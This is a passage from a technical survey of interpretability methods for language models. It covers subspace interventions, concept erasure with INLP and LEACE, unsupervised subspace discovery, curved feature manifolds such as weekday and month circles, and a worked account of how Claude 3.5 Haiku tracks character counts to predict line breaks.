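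Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method so that it also learns the size of each subspace. They applied it to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, which they asked to say "yes" if an amount of money lay between two limits. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task:

| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
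|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the two limits | 70% | about 60% |
| The two limits as a single range | 72% | about 60% |

The two algorithms that check limits did better in the comparison. A subspace for the lower limit, trained on one price range, also scored 95% on a range not used in training. Such transfer matters because a search through enough dimensions can raise the score even in a network with random weights.

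*MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), compares DAS with other methods on the same tasks. One variable is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice science question. In the model Gemma-2 2B, DAS averaged 76% IIA across layers for this variable, compared with 64% for selected principal components, 54% for selected sparse autoencoder features and 43% for patching the whole activation. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, every method scored between 29% and 33%. Gemma may not add by carrying, or it may store the carried digit in a form that no flat subspace isolates. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), nonlinear methods have since improved substantially on the benchmark's results for locating variables, although a flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm appear to fit.

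### Removing a variable

Erasure extends ablation from one direction to a whole subspace, replacing h with (I − P)h or a close variant. Researchers use it to test what a model needs and to stop a classifier from relying on a variable such as gender. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), removing a subspace for months cut the probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%, and removing one for weekdays cut the probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing a random subspace had no effect.

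Deleting the direction that one probe uses may not remove a variable, because a new probe can often find another direction that encodes it. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, projects the data onto the classifier's nullspace (the directions that the classifier ignores), and repeats with a new classifier until no linear classifier beats guessing. Thirty-five rounds on word embeddings reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%.

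*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single projection along the difference between class means gives protection comparable to thirty-five rounds, with less damage to the rest of the space. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explained why this can work by proving that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. A linear score's average over a class equals its value at the class mean, so if the means are equal, the score has the same average in every class and a probe gains nothing by using it.

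LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two classes, its formula reduces to

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose an activation has two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, and the classes differ only in the mean of the first entry. An ordinary projection would set that entry to zero and turn (2, 1) into (0, 1). LEACE turns it into (0.5, 1), because it keeps the part of the first entry that can be predicted from the second. On average, the squared change is 0.75 instead of 1.

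When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories, such as noun and verb, from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 of the 768 and still hadn't finished. Removing 360 dimensions takes away, on average, 47% of the squared length of a random direction, so it must also damage unrelated features. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT relies on parts of speech. INLP did the most damage in layer 6 and LEACE in layer 11. LEACE's result is more credible because it removes far fewer dimensions.

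Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to remove linearly readable information about parts of speech from every layer of larger models. This raised the loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. The result is strong evidence that the model depends on this information.

The guarantee covers only linear probes. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP, a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. If two classes form concentric circles, they have the same mean, so LEACE would not change them, but a probe that measures distance from the center could still tell them apart. The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole, and Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may still be readable among nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even when two groups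 have equal means, a linear score can rank members of one above members of the other more than half the time.

A useful edit may also work for the wrong reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines the removal of subspaces that track the language of a text. The version that gave the most correct answers to math problems did worse when answers also had to be in the problem's language. Switching the language of the worked examples in the prompt, without editing the activations, produced the same trade-off. The edit seems to have helped by changing the language the model worked in. The subspaces also did not contain all the language information.

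### Finding subspaces without labels

The methods described so far require the analyst to name the variable first, so they are for manipulation. Huang and Hahn developed neighbor distance minimization (NDM) to find subspaces from activations alone, which would make the subspaces useful for orientation too.

They start by noting that many features exclude each other. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "of". Such features can share a few dimensions with little interference, while features that often occur together need directions closer to perpendicular. It therefore helps a model to put each group of alternatives in its own subspace, with superposition inside the subspace but not between subspaces.

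NDM learns a rotation R and cuts each rotated activation into blocks. Let xₙ⁽ˢ⁾ be block s of activation n, and let yₙ⁽ˢ⁾ be its nearest neighbor among the same blocks of the other activations. With N activations, training chooses R to minimize

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(xₙ⁽ˢ⁾, yₙ⁽ˢ⁾)

Suppose a model stores weekdays in one plane and months in another, each with varying strength. In the weekday plane, the activations lie along seven rays, so most have a close neighbor. A block that combines one weekday axis with one month axis mixes two unrelated quantities, so its points scatter and the distances between neighbors grow. NDM sets the block sizes by starting with small, equal blocks and merging any two whose mutual information is too high.

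In a toy model that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, NDM separated the groups almost perfectly. Huang and Hahn also tested NDM on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information whose location earlier research had established, such as the previous token and the subject's name. They patched one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces matter equally and close to 1 if only one matters. The average was 0.71 for NDM, 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of sparse autoencoder features, 0.38 for the better of two PCA versions and 0.21 for a random rotation.

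NDM's lead over sparse autoencoders is less secure than it looks from the averages. Huang and Hahn report NDM with its best settings, and before they adjusted for the size or variance of the subspaces, the clustered features scored higher on two of the five tests.

The subspaces are often easy to interpret. Huang and Hahn interpreted a subspace by looking for other inputs whose activations point in a similar direction within it. For one occurrence of the word "a", four subspaces in the same layer encoded the current word, the previous word ("under"), the position in the text (around 118) and the topic (licenses and permission). These roles were mostly consistent across inputs, though some small subspaces had no clear meaning.

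They also tested two larger models on prompts that contradict facts learned in training, such as a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a question about the field of his prize. Without edits, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered from the text about 60% of the time. To disable recall of the learned fact, they patched in activations from a version of the prompt with an invented name in place of Planck's. Doing this in a single subspace of 256 dimensions, out of 1,536, made the model answer from the text every time. Patching the same subspace from a version that disrupted only copying from the text had no effect, while a different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only the copying. This is NDM's most impressive result, because the method separated the two processes without any information that they were distinct. NDM does not yet find small variables, because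 its blocks in language models start at 32 dimensions and a variable like sentiment may need far fewer.

### Size, overlap and shape

Choosing the dimension is a problem for the supervised methods too. If the subspace is too small, a patch copies only part of the variable. In the weekday plane, copying just the e₁ coordinate from Friday to Tuesday gives (−0.90, 0.78), which is closest to Thursday. If the subspace is too large, the patch also copies other variables.

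The size of the subspace varies widely between studies. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses one dimension. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) found that two learned dimensions gave nearly full control of a choice in Qwen2.5-3B and four gave full control, while directions built by hand did no better than the baseline. In Alpaca, each yes-or-no variable took up 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. A model seems unlikely to need so many dimensions to store one bit, and the BERT result suggests that such a subspace may also hold the information from which the variable is computed. Repeating the test at several sizes, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does, is a sensible precaution.

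Because of superposition, even a subspace of the right size may overlap with the subspaces of other variables. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 409 perpendicular subspaces of ten dimensions each, so if the model has more variables than that, some of their subspaces must overlap. In the worked example, suppose another feature has the direction f = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Since f·v = 0.48, the patch also changes the reading of f, from 4.6 to about 4.89. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) therefore considers almost orthogonal features as a way to isolate interventions. Huang and Hahn's argument suggests that overlap within a group of alternatives does little harm, since a patch replaces one alternative with another. Overlap between variables that are active together is more serious, because a patch may then change the output through a feature unrelated to the patched variable.

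A subspace also doesn't specify which of its points occur as activations. The same matrix P describes a plane whether the activations in it form a circle, seven separate clusters or a filled disc. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tries to capture some of this missing information with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that divides activation space into regions and gives each one a center and a few local directions. For weekdays, the centers could mark the seven days, and the local directions could show how activations vary around each center.

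A subspace that encodes a variable can also contain points that the model never produces. This matters little for patching, because the patched-in point comes from running the model on a source input. It matters much more when an analyst wants to choose a new value or explain how the model computes one. For example, the representations of character counts that Gurnee and colleagues studied lie along a curve in a six-dimensional subspace, and most points in that subspace are far from the curve.

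## Curved manifolds that encode a variable

The arrangement of the seven points in the weekday plane shows which days are close together. Neither the projection matrix P nor a list of seven labels contains this information. An analyst could recover it by comparing the seven directions, but the linear representation hypothesis gives no reason to do so. Under that hypothesis, the inner product of 0.62 between Monday and Tuesday is interference, an unwanted side effect of storing features too close together, whereas if the manifold is the unit, it reflects how similar the two days are, because the model puts similar days close together.

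The best argument for manifolds is that a curve with one coordinate can describe a variable without dividing it into categories. This argument is stronger for continuous variables such as temperature than for weekdays, because temperature has no natural list of directions. An analyst who divides it into "cold", "mild" and "hot" has to choose where to cut, and another analyst could reasonably choose differently.

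Let Z be the set of values that a variable can take, and let φ be a function that gives each value a point in activation space. If φ is smooth and never gives two values the same point, the set of points φ(Z) is a feature manifold. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates that locate a point on it, and its embedding dimension is the number of flat dimensions needed to contain it. The weekday circle has intrinsic dimension 1 and embedding dimension 2. The curve

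φ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√2

also has intrinsic dimension 1, because θ alone locates a point, but it winds through four dimensions. A manifold can be a surface too. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that colors in Llama-3.1-8B lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue and lightness as coordinates. Its intrinsic dimension is 2, and it needs at least three flat dimensions.

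These counts leave out strength, so an analyst who wants only the shape can rescale all the activations to the same length.

### When a plane holds a single feature

Chris Olah and Josh Batson discussed feature manifolds in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), using the orientation of curves in images as their example. The starting point for language models came a year later in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), where Engels, Michaud and colleagues defined multidimensional features precisely and searched for them.

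Engels and colleagues use "feature" for any function that maps some of the inputs to vectors with a fixed number of dimensions. That alone is too broad, since anyone could combine two unrelated directions and call the result a two-dimensional feature. They therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that make it either separable or a mixture. It is separable if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as latitude and longitude might be. It is a mixture if its points fall into two sets that do not overlap, one of which lies in fewer dimensions (b = 0). Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction. A feature that is neither is irreducible.

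Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b under any rotation. Confusingly, a higher index means that the feature is less separable. Their ε-mixture index is the largest share of the feature's points that fit into one thin, flat band:

M = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

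Here f is the feature's vector, v and c set the direction and position of the band, and ε is 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. On the weekday circle, no band contains more than two of the seven days, so the mixture index is 2/7, or 29%. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, the other six days would have zero projection onto Monday's direction, so the mixture index would be 6/7, or 86%.

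Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping the entries of a sparse dictionary that point in similar directions. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and ran both tests on planes within each group. Of 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the ones for weekdays, years of the 20th century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. Weekdays and months formed circles in calendar order in both GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable groups. There may be few irreducible features, or most may have more than two dimensions.

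### Arithmetic with days and months

They then tested whether models use the circles. One set of prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", covered every combination of seven days and seven durations. Another set did the same for the twelve months.

| Model | Weekday problems solved | Month problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
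| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing a day or month at random would solve about 7 and 12 problems, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic.

For the two models that could do the task, Engels and colleagues took the activation at the starting day, reduced it to its top five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. They then replaced the point on the circle with the point for another day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation, and usually more than replacing all five components. Since everything else was at its average, the model must have taken the day from this plane.

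The plane they found through the sparse dictionary also worked. They scored each edit by the model's preference for the old answer over the new one, so lower is better. At layer 8 of Mistral, the dictionary's plane scored −2.01 and the fitted plane scored −2.58. When they applied the same two planes at layer 6, the dictionary's plane still scored −2.32, but the fitted plane scored 0.03, which means it had lost its effect. The dictionary's plane therefore appears to be more stable across layers than one from a probe fitted to a single layer's activations.

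Engels and colleagues also tested points that the model would not normally produce, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. At layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended on the angle. This rules out some alternatives, but not the seven separate directions, because a later layer that picked the highest-scoring of seven detectors would divide the plane into the same wedges.

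The weekday activations clustered at seven points around the circle, with nothing in between. Engels and colleagues therefore wrote phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and found that at layer 30 of Mistral the activation for the first shifted toward Sunday and the activation for the second toward Tuesday. This is the kind of evidence Olah had in mind with "midnight on Tuesday". It shows that Mistral can represent times between the days, though Engels and colleagues did not test whether the model uses them.

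### Distance along the curve

Knowing that values lie on a circle in the right order doesn't tell us what the distances between them mean. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) develops a theory of these distances. It defines a feature, again more broadly than usual, as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance d between any two of them. For dates, d could be the number of days between them, going the shorter way around the year. The model represents a value z as a vector φ(z) of length 1, multiplied by the feature's strength.

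The theory needs two assumptions. One is that φ is continuous and gives different values different points. For a closed and bounded set of values, it follows that the manifold has the same topology as the set, so a cycle becomes a closed loop and a timeline becomes an open curve. The other assumption is that, for values close to each other, the cosine similarity of their vectors depends only on the distance between them:

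φ(z)·φ(z′) = g(d²)

where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero and is the same everywhere on the manifold. The argument then takes four steps:

1. For two vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2φ(z)·φ(z′), which equals 2 − 2g(d²).
2. Since g(0) = 1, this is approximately −2g′(0)d² when d is small. The two points are therefore about c·d apart, with c = √(−2g′(0)).
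3. Any path from one value to another consists of many short steps. Each is c times as long on the manifold as in the set of values, so the whole path is too.
4. The shortest path between two values therefore corresponds to the shortest path along the manifold, and the lengths differ only by the factor c.

On the weekday circle, c is 2π/7, or about 0.90. For days that are one, two and three apart, the distances along the circle are 0.90, 1.80 and 2.69, which are proportional to the number of days. The straight-line distances are 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95, which grow less than proportionally.

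Modell and colleagues checked the theory on colors, dates and years. For color names and dates, they used embeddings from an OpenAI model that turns whole texts into vectors. For the years 1900 to 1999, they used activations from GPT-2 and passed them through a sparse autoencoder. To estimate distances along each manifold, they linked every point to its nearest neighbors and measured the shortest route through the links. Dates formed a loop, and distances along it had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Colors also formed a loop, in the order of the color wheel, but distances along it matched differences in hue much less closely.

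The years were almost perfectly in order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were too far apart for distances along the curve to match the number of years. Modell and colleagues then measured the distance between years on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and its correlation with distance along the curve rose to 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. It makes sense that a model would represent recent years in more detail, but this is weaker support for the theory than the result for dates, because the researchers chose the scale after the simpler one had failed. For any smooth curve, some scale will make the distances fit, so the theory makes a testable prediction only once the analyst has chosen a distance.

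### Rays as a special case

The linear representation hypothesis describes an activation as a sum of scaled directions. Bhalla and colleagues replace the directions with manifolds, in a model that they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

h = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), with i in S and mᵢ on the manifold Mᵢ

S is the small set of manifolds active on this input, mᵢ is a position on manifold i, and fᵢ places that position in activation space. If Mᵢ is a ray in the direction dᵢ, the only thing that can vary is the distance zᵢ from the origin, so its term is zᵢdᵢ. If every manifold is a ray, the sum is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, which is the linear representation hypothesis up to a constant vector. A rude question about Tuesday might combine both kinds of term:

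h = r(cos θ e₁ + sin θ e₂) + z₁d_rude + z₂d_question

Features still combine by addition, which is Olah's more important requirement. Superposition is also still possible, and occurs when the embedding dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than the dimension of the activation.

The mixture of manifolds is a more general model and so easier to fit, but it needs a restriction on what counts as a unit before an experiment could refute it. If any curve or surface counts, one could merge "rude" and "question" into a single two-dimensional manifold and the equation would still hold. Engels and colleagues prevent this in their own model by allowing only irreducible features. They point out that this makes their version stricter than the one-dimensional hypothesis, since any multidimensional feature is a sum of one-dimensional ones, but not every such sum is irreducible. Bhalla and colleagues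 do not claim that real networks satisfy the mixture of manifolds. They use it mainly to work out what a sparse autoencoder would do if a network did.

### Where the curvature comes from

Nobody tells a language model to arrange the months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the arrangement to how often words appear near each other. They start with word embeddings, which learn from little else. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

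log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words appear together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each appears at all. Training gives each word coordinates from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of these numbers.

For two months, the entry in the matrix depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and March have about the same value as June and August. Each row for a month is therefore the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are sines and cosines. If x is a month's position in the year, running from −1 to 1, its coordinates are

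a₁cos πx, a₁sin πx, a₂cos 2πx, a₂sin 2πx, …

The first two coordinates form a circle, and the rest add ripples in further dimensions. The sizes aₙ shrink as n grows, so a plot of the two main components looks like a clean circle. In the formula that Karkada and colleagues derive, if the association between dates fades over about half a year, a₂ is half as large as a₁ and a₃ is a third as large. Historical years do not wrap around, so similar reasoning gives them an open, rippled curve.

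Linear probes do so well on curved representations because a weighted sum of the waves can approximate a straight line. For dates spread evenly over a year, the first pair of coordinates explains 61% of the variance in the day of the year, the first two pairs explain 76%, and the first three explain 83%.

Karkada and colleagues deleted all 144 entries that link months to months from Wikipedia co-occurrence statistics. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. The months' relations to these seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but their relations to words with no season, such as "one" to "seventeen", were not.

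The proofs cover only word embeddings. The predicted curves also match those in large language models, but these models use context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer, and the theory doesn't explain how.

If text statistics alone can produce a circle, a model may have one that it never uses for anything circular, as is likely the case in GPT-2.

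Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained small networks on problems such as addition modulo p, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. These networks often memorize their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, start to solve new ones, which researchers call grokking. Hwang and Park measured how far a network's answers broke the rules of the task, for example by comparing its predictions for x + y and y + x. Across 20 training runs per task, networks solved new examples once the violations fell below a certain level. The vectors for the numbers usually formed a visible loop only after that.

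Other tasks produced other shapes. When the networks learned distances between the points of a graph, their vectors reproduced the graph's layout, and when they learned which of two people was older or taller, the vectors formed a grid. Hwang and Park also added a penalty for breaking the rules, and networks generalized sooner, up to a hundred times sooner in one setting. This is good evidence that learning the rules drives generalization, but weaker evidence about the shape, because the networks could already do the task before the loop was clearly visible. Hwang and Park prove that the rules of addition lead to a closed curve, but they assume most of what needs explaining, which is that the numbers already lie on a one-dimensional continuum whose ends meet.

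A third explanation is lack of space. To distinguish 150 values with perpendicular directions, a model would need 150 dimensions. On a flat circle of radius 1, neighboring values would be only 0.042 apart, so a little noise could make them indistinguishable. On the four-dimensional curve φ(θ) from the start of this section, whose vectors also have length 1, neighboring values are 0.094 apart. The drawback is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. For two points separated by an angle t, the similarity is (cos t + cos 3t)/2, which falls to −0.27 at 66 degrees and rises to 0.27 at 114 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues, who found rippled curves of this kind for character counts, call the effect ringing. They reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbors on either side and repelled all the others.

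Modell and colleagues point out that extra dimensions also let later layers read off more functions of the variable. A weighted sum of a flat circle's two coordinates can peak only once around the circle. If the representation also includes cos 3θ and sin 3θ, a linear map can read off a function that peaks three times.

It is hard to tell from the shape of a curve which explanation is right. Gurnee and colleagues also built a toy model in which they specified how similar each pair of points on a circle should ideally be, then kept the five leading eigenvectors of that table of similarities. Karkada and colleagues do essentially the same calculation using similarities that come from text, and both calculations produce ripples. Separating the two accounts would require changing the text statistics without changing how finely the model needs to distinguish the values, or the reverse.

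### Doubts about the curves

Bhalla and colleagues concede in a footnote that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They mean curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and treat the strict mathematical definition as a working assumption. That definition fits weekdays poorly, because a smooth curve is continuous and there are few activations between one day and the next. Modell and colleagues' theory also covers sets of separate values, which become separate points, but calling the weekdays a manifold in this sense adds little to calling them "seven points in a circle". The word is more useful for the dates of the year, because a single curve summarizes 365 points that would otherwise need individual labels.

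A more serious worry is that averaging may create the smoothness. Gurnee and colleagues drew their curve through 150 mean activations, one for each character count. If individual activations scatter by an amount s, the mean of n of them is off by only about s/√n, so even a shapeless cloud will give a smooth curve if its center shifts slowly as the count rises. Probes they trained on individual activations had a typical error of five characters, so a single token's position on the curve is much less certain than the smooth curve makes it look.

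Engels et al. and Modell et al. plotted individual activations or embeddings instead of averages of this kind, and still found loops and curves. However, they first used a dictionary or PCA to remove other variation, and Modell et al. report that the components they discarded often had clear structure too. Interventions answer the concern about averages better. When Bhalla et al. moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. The model therefore responds sensibly to points between the averages, though ordinary text may never produce them.

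Fitting a curve usually requires labels, which is the main practical objection to this approach. An analyst must already suspect that the model represents dates to draw a curve for them, and must also guess how the model represents distance between dates to test distances on the curve. Modell and colleagues say that this does not scale, and that the right distance is unclear for something like emotions. Gurnee and colleagues found known continuous variables straightforward to study, but expect difficulty with concepts that are hard to describe with coordinates.

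Proponents answer that researchers can search for manifolds without labels, as Engels and colleagues did by grouping dictionary entries that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead group entries by whether they tend to switch on together or exclude each other, after allowing for how common each one is. In Llama-3.1-8B, this method recovered manifolds for temperature, color and political bias. It also found one they had not been looking for, which encodes how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. They still consider the method unreliable because many dictionary entries respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the groups.

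Researchers at Goodfire, where much of this work took place, doubt that assembling curves from separate directions is the most efficient approach. They have since built block-sparse featurizers, which divide an activation into blocks of several coordinates and require most blocks, rather than most single coordinates, to be zero. Each block can then represent a whole curve or surface. The researchers report that every version they tried recovered manifolds. An analyst can therefore find a curve without first naming its variable, but still has to work out what the variable is.

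## Character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku, seen in each view

Features, subspaces and manifolds may be three descriptions of the same object, in which case an analyst can use whichever suits the job. Gurnee and colleagues make the most detailed case for this position in a study Anthropic first published in October 2025. They used each of the three views to describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in a line of text, and traced how the model computes and uses this count.

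### Will the next word fit?

Source code, email archives and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text well has to predict where lines end. Suppose a passage has lines of up to 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters and leaves 8. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 with the space before it and the period after it, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits on the line.

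Unlike a person, who can see the edge of the page, the model receives only a series of token numbers, which give neither the length of a token nor the width of a line. It has to infer the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, subtract that count from the width, and compare the result with the length of a word it has not yet written.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and added new ones at the last word boundary within every k characters, with k from 15 to 150 in steps of 5, so they knew the true character count at every token. By the third line of a passage, Claude predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

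### Four descriptions of one count

Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of the character count is curved. A linear probe after layer 1 (the second layer, as numbering starts at 0) explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, which seems to support the simplest hypothesis, that the model stores the count along a single direction. But linear probes can also do well on curved representations.

Gurnee and colleagues began by finding the features, using a dictionary of 10 million entries from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. On the word "called" in the aluminum example, one active feature seemed to respond to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to counts of about 45 to 65. The team then averaged each feature's activation at every count and found ten features with smooth peaks at different points along the line. Their ranges overlap, so at most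 counts two are active. The ranges also widen as the count rises, so the features represent high counts less precisely than low ones.

To find the subspace, the team averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. Within these six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three components. The ten features tile this curve. When the team rebuilt the activations from those features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

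The fourth description is a set of 150 logistic probes, one for each count, which the team trained together as a classifier.

| Description | How to read the count from an activation | What Gurnee and colleagues find it best for |
|---|---|---|
| Ten features | Which features are active, and how strongly | Getting oriented |
| Six-dimensional subspace | The activation's projection onto the subspace | Intervening |
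| One-dimensional curve | The point on the curve nearest to that projection | Explaining how the model builds and uses the count |
| 150 probes | The probability that the probes give to each count | Analyzing attention heads |

The probes are useful for studying attention heads because a head acts on activations through fixed matrices. An analyst can multiply all 150 probe vectors by a head's matrix to see what the head does to each count. In the curve view, a longer projection means that the model represents the count more confidently.

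### Adding up the characters

The vector that the model assigns to each token already encodes the token's length. Attention heads in layer 0 combine these lengths into a rough count. Each head uses the newline at the start of the line as a default target. It attends only to the newline for the first few tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the amount of attention on the newline depends on how far the line has progressed.

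The head converts this into a character count at about four characters per token. For example, a head might attend only to the newline for the first 4 tokens and then cover up to 8 more. While it attends only to the newline, it writes a count of about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Once the newline is out of range, the line must have at least 12 tokens, so the head writes about 12 × 4 = 48. It also adjusts the estimate when the tokens it covers are longer or shorter than average.

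One such head can only move its output along a nearly straight line. Several heads can make a curve if their outputs change over different ranges of the count. In a simplified case, one head's output goes from 0 to e₁ as the count rises from 0 to 50, and another's goes from 0 to e₂ as the count rises from 50 to 100. Their sum moves along e₁, then turns a corner and moves in the direction of e₂. More heads give more corners, and gradual changes round them off. In Claude, five heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Layer 1 heads use this estimate to make a better one, and eleven heads from the two layers reach 0.97.

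### Sensing the end of the line

The model stores the width of a line at the newline that ends it, on a curve much like the one for the character count. It compares the two to find out how much room is left, using what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads.

An attention head uses linear maps to compute a query from the current token's activation and a key from an earlier token's activation. The larger their inner product, the more strongly the head attends to the earlier token. In a boundary head, these maps twist the curve for character count relative to the curve for line width, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends most strongly to the earlier newline when the line is almost full.

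A flat circle is enough to show how this works. Put count i at the angle iω and width k at the angle kω, where ω is some small angle per character. If the head rotates the count by an extra sω, the inner product is

cos((k − i − s)ω)

This is largest when k − i = s, that is, when s characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width, so the model doesn't need separate rules for 50-character and 80-character lines.

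Gurnee and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional count could not support this comparison, because a head could only multiply the count by the width, and the product would keep growing with no natural threshold. But with one extra constant coordinate, a head could subtract the width from the count. For count i and width k, the query (i, 1) and the key (1, −k) have the inner product i − k, which rises as the line fills up. However, this score changes very little from one character to the next compared with its whole range, so precision is a better reason for using a curve.

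One boundary head isn't precise enough either. The first one the team studied produced similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Claude uses about three such heads in a layer, each peaking at a different distance from the end of the line. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but together the outputs trace a curve in two dimensions that separates all the values of characters remaining. After finding the first head, the team predicted there would be more, because a single head could not produce a curved output. The prediction was correct, which is good evidence that they had understood the mechanism.

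### Breaking the line

The model still has to compare the characters remaining with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the model, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations for each number of characters remaining, i, and separately for each next-token length, j, with both running from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages turned out to lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. To represent every combination of i and j, the team added the averages in pairs, one from each set. If one treats both sets as straight lines, each sum is roughly

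i·a + j·b

where a and b are perpendicular vectors. A linear map can read off j − i from this. In the aluminum example it gets 10 − 8 = 2, so the word doesn't fit, while for "tin" with its space it gets 4 − 8 = −4. A flat boundary at j = i separates the two decisions.

When the team applied the boundary from these averages to individual tokens in real text, it predicted the true line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. That is, a randomly chosen token before a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's wrong guesses about the next word. The result shows that a simple boundary can make the decision fairly well, but not that the later layers use this one.

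Something else must also affect Claude's decision to break the line. A fully general method would give the newline the probability of every word that is too long to fit. The team compared Claude's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and the two differed too much for Claude to be using this method.

### Why the curve ripples

A model that lacks room for 150 perpendicular directions could instead store the counts along a single ray. But if neighboring counts must be some minimum distance apart to stay distinguishable despite noise, the vector for 150 has to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and the rescaling step before each layer would remove most of that difference in length. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between these two extremes. Its vectors all have roughly the same length, so the curve has to bend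 repeatedly to keep neighboring counts apart, and these bends are the ripples.

The mathematics is easiest for counts on a closed loop. Suppose that the ideal similarity between two counts is a narrow peak, high for neighbors and zero for all others. Any such function of the angle t between them is a sum of waves, c₀ + c₁cos t + c₂cos 2t and so on. The constant takes up one dimension and each wave takes up two, so five dimensions have room for only the first two waves. If all five dimensions have equal weight, the similarity becomes

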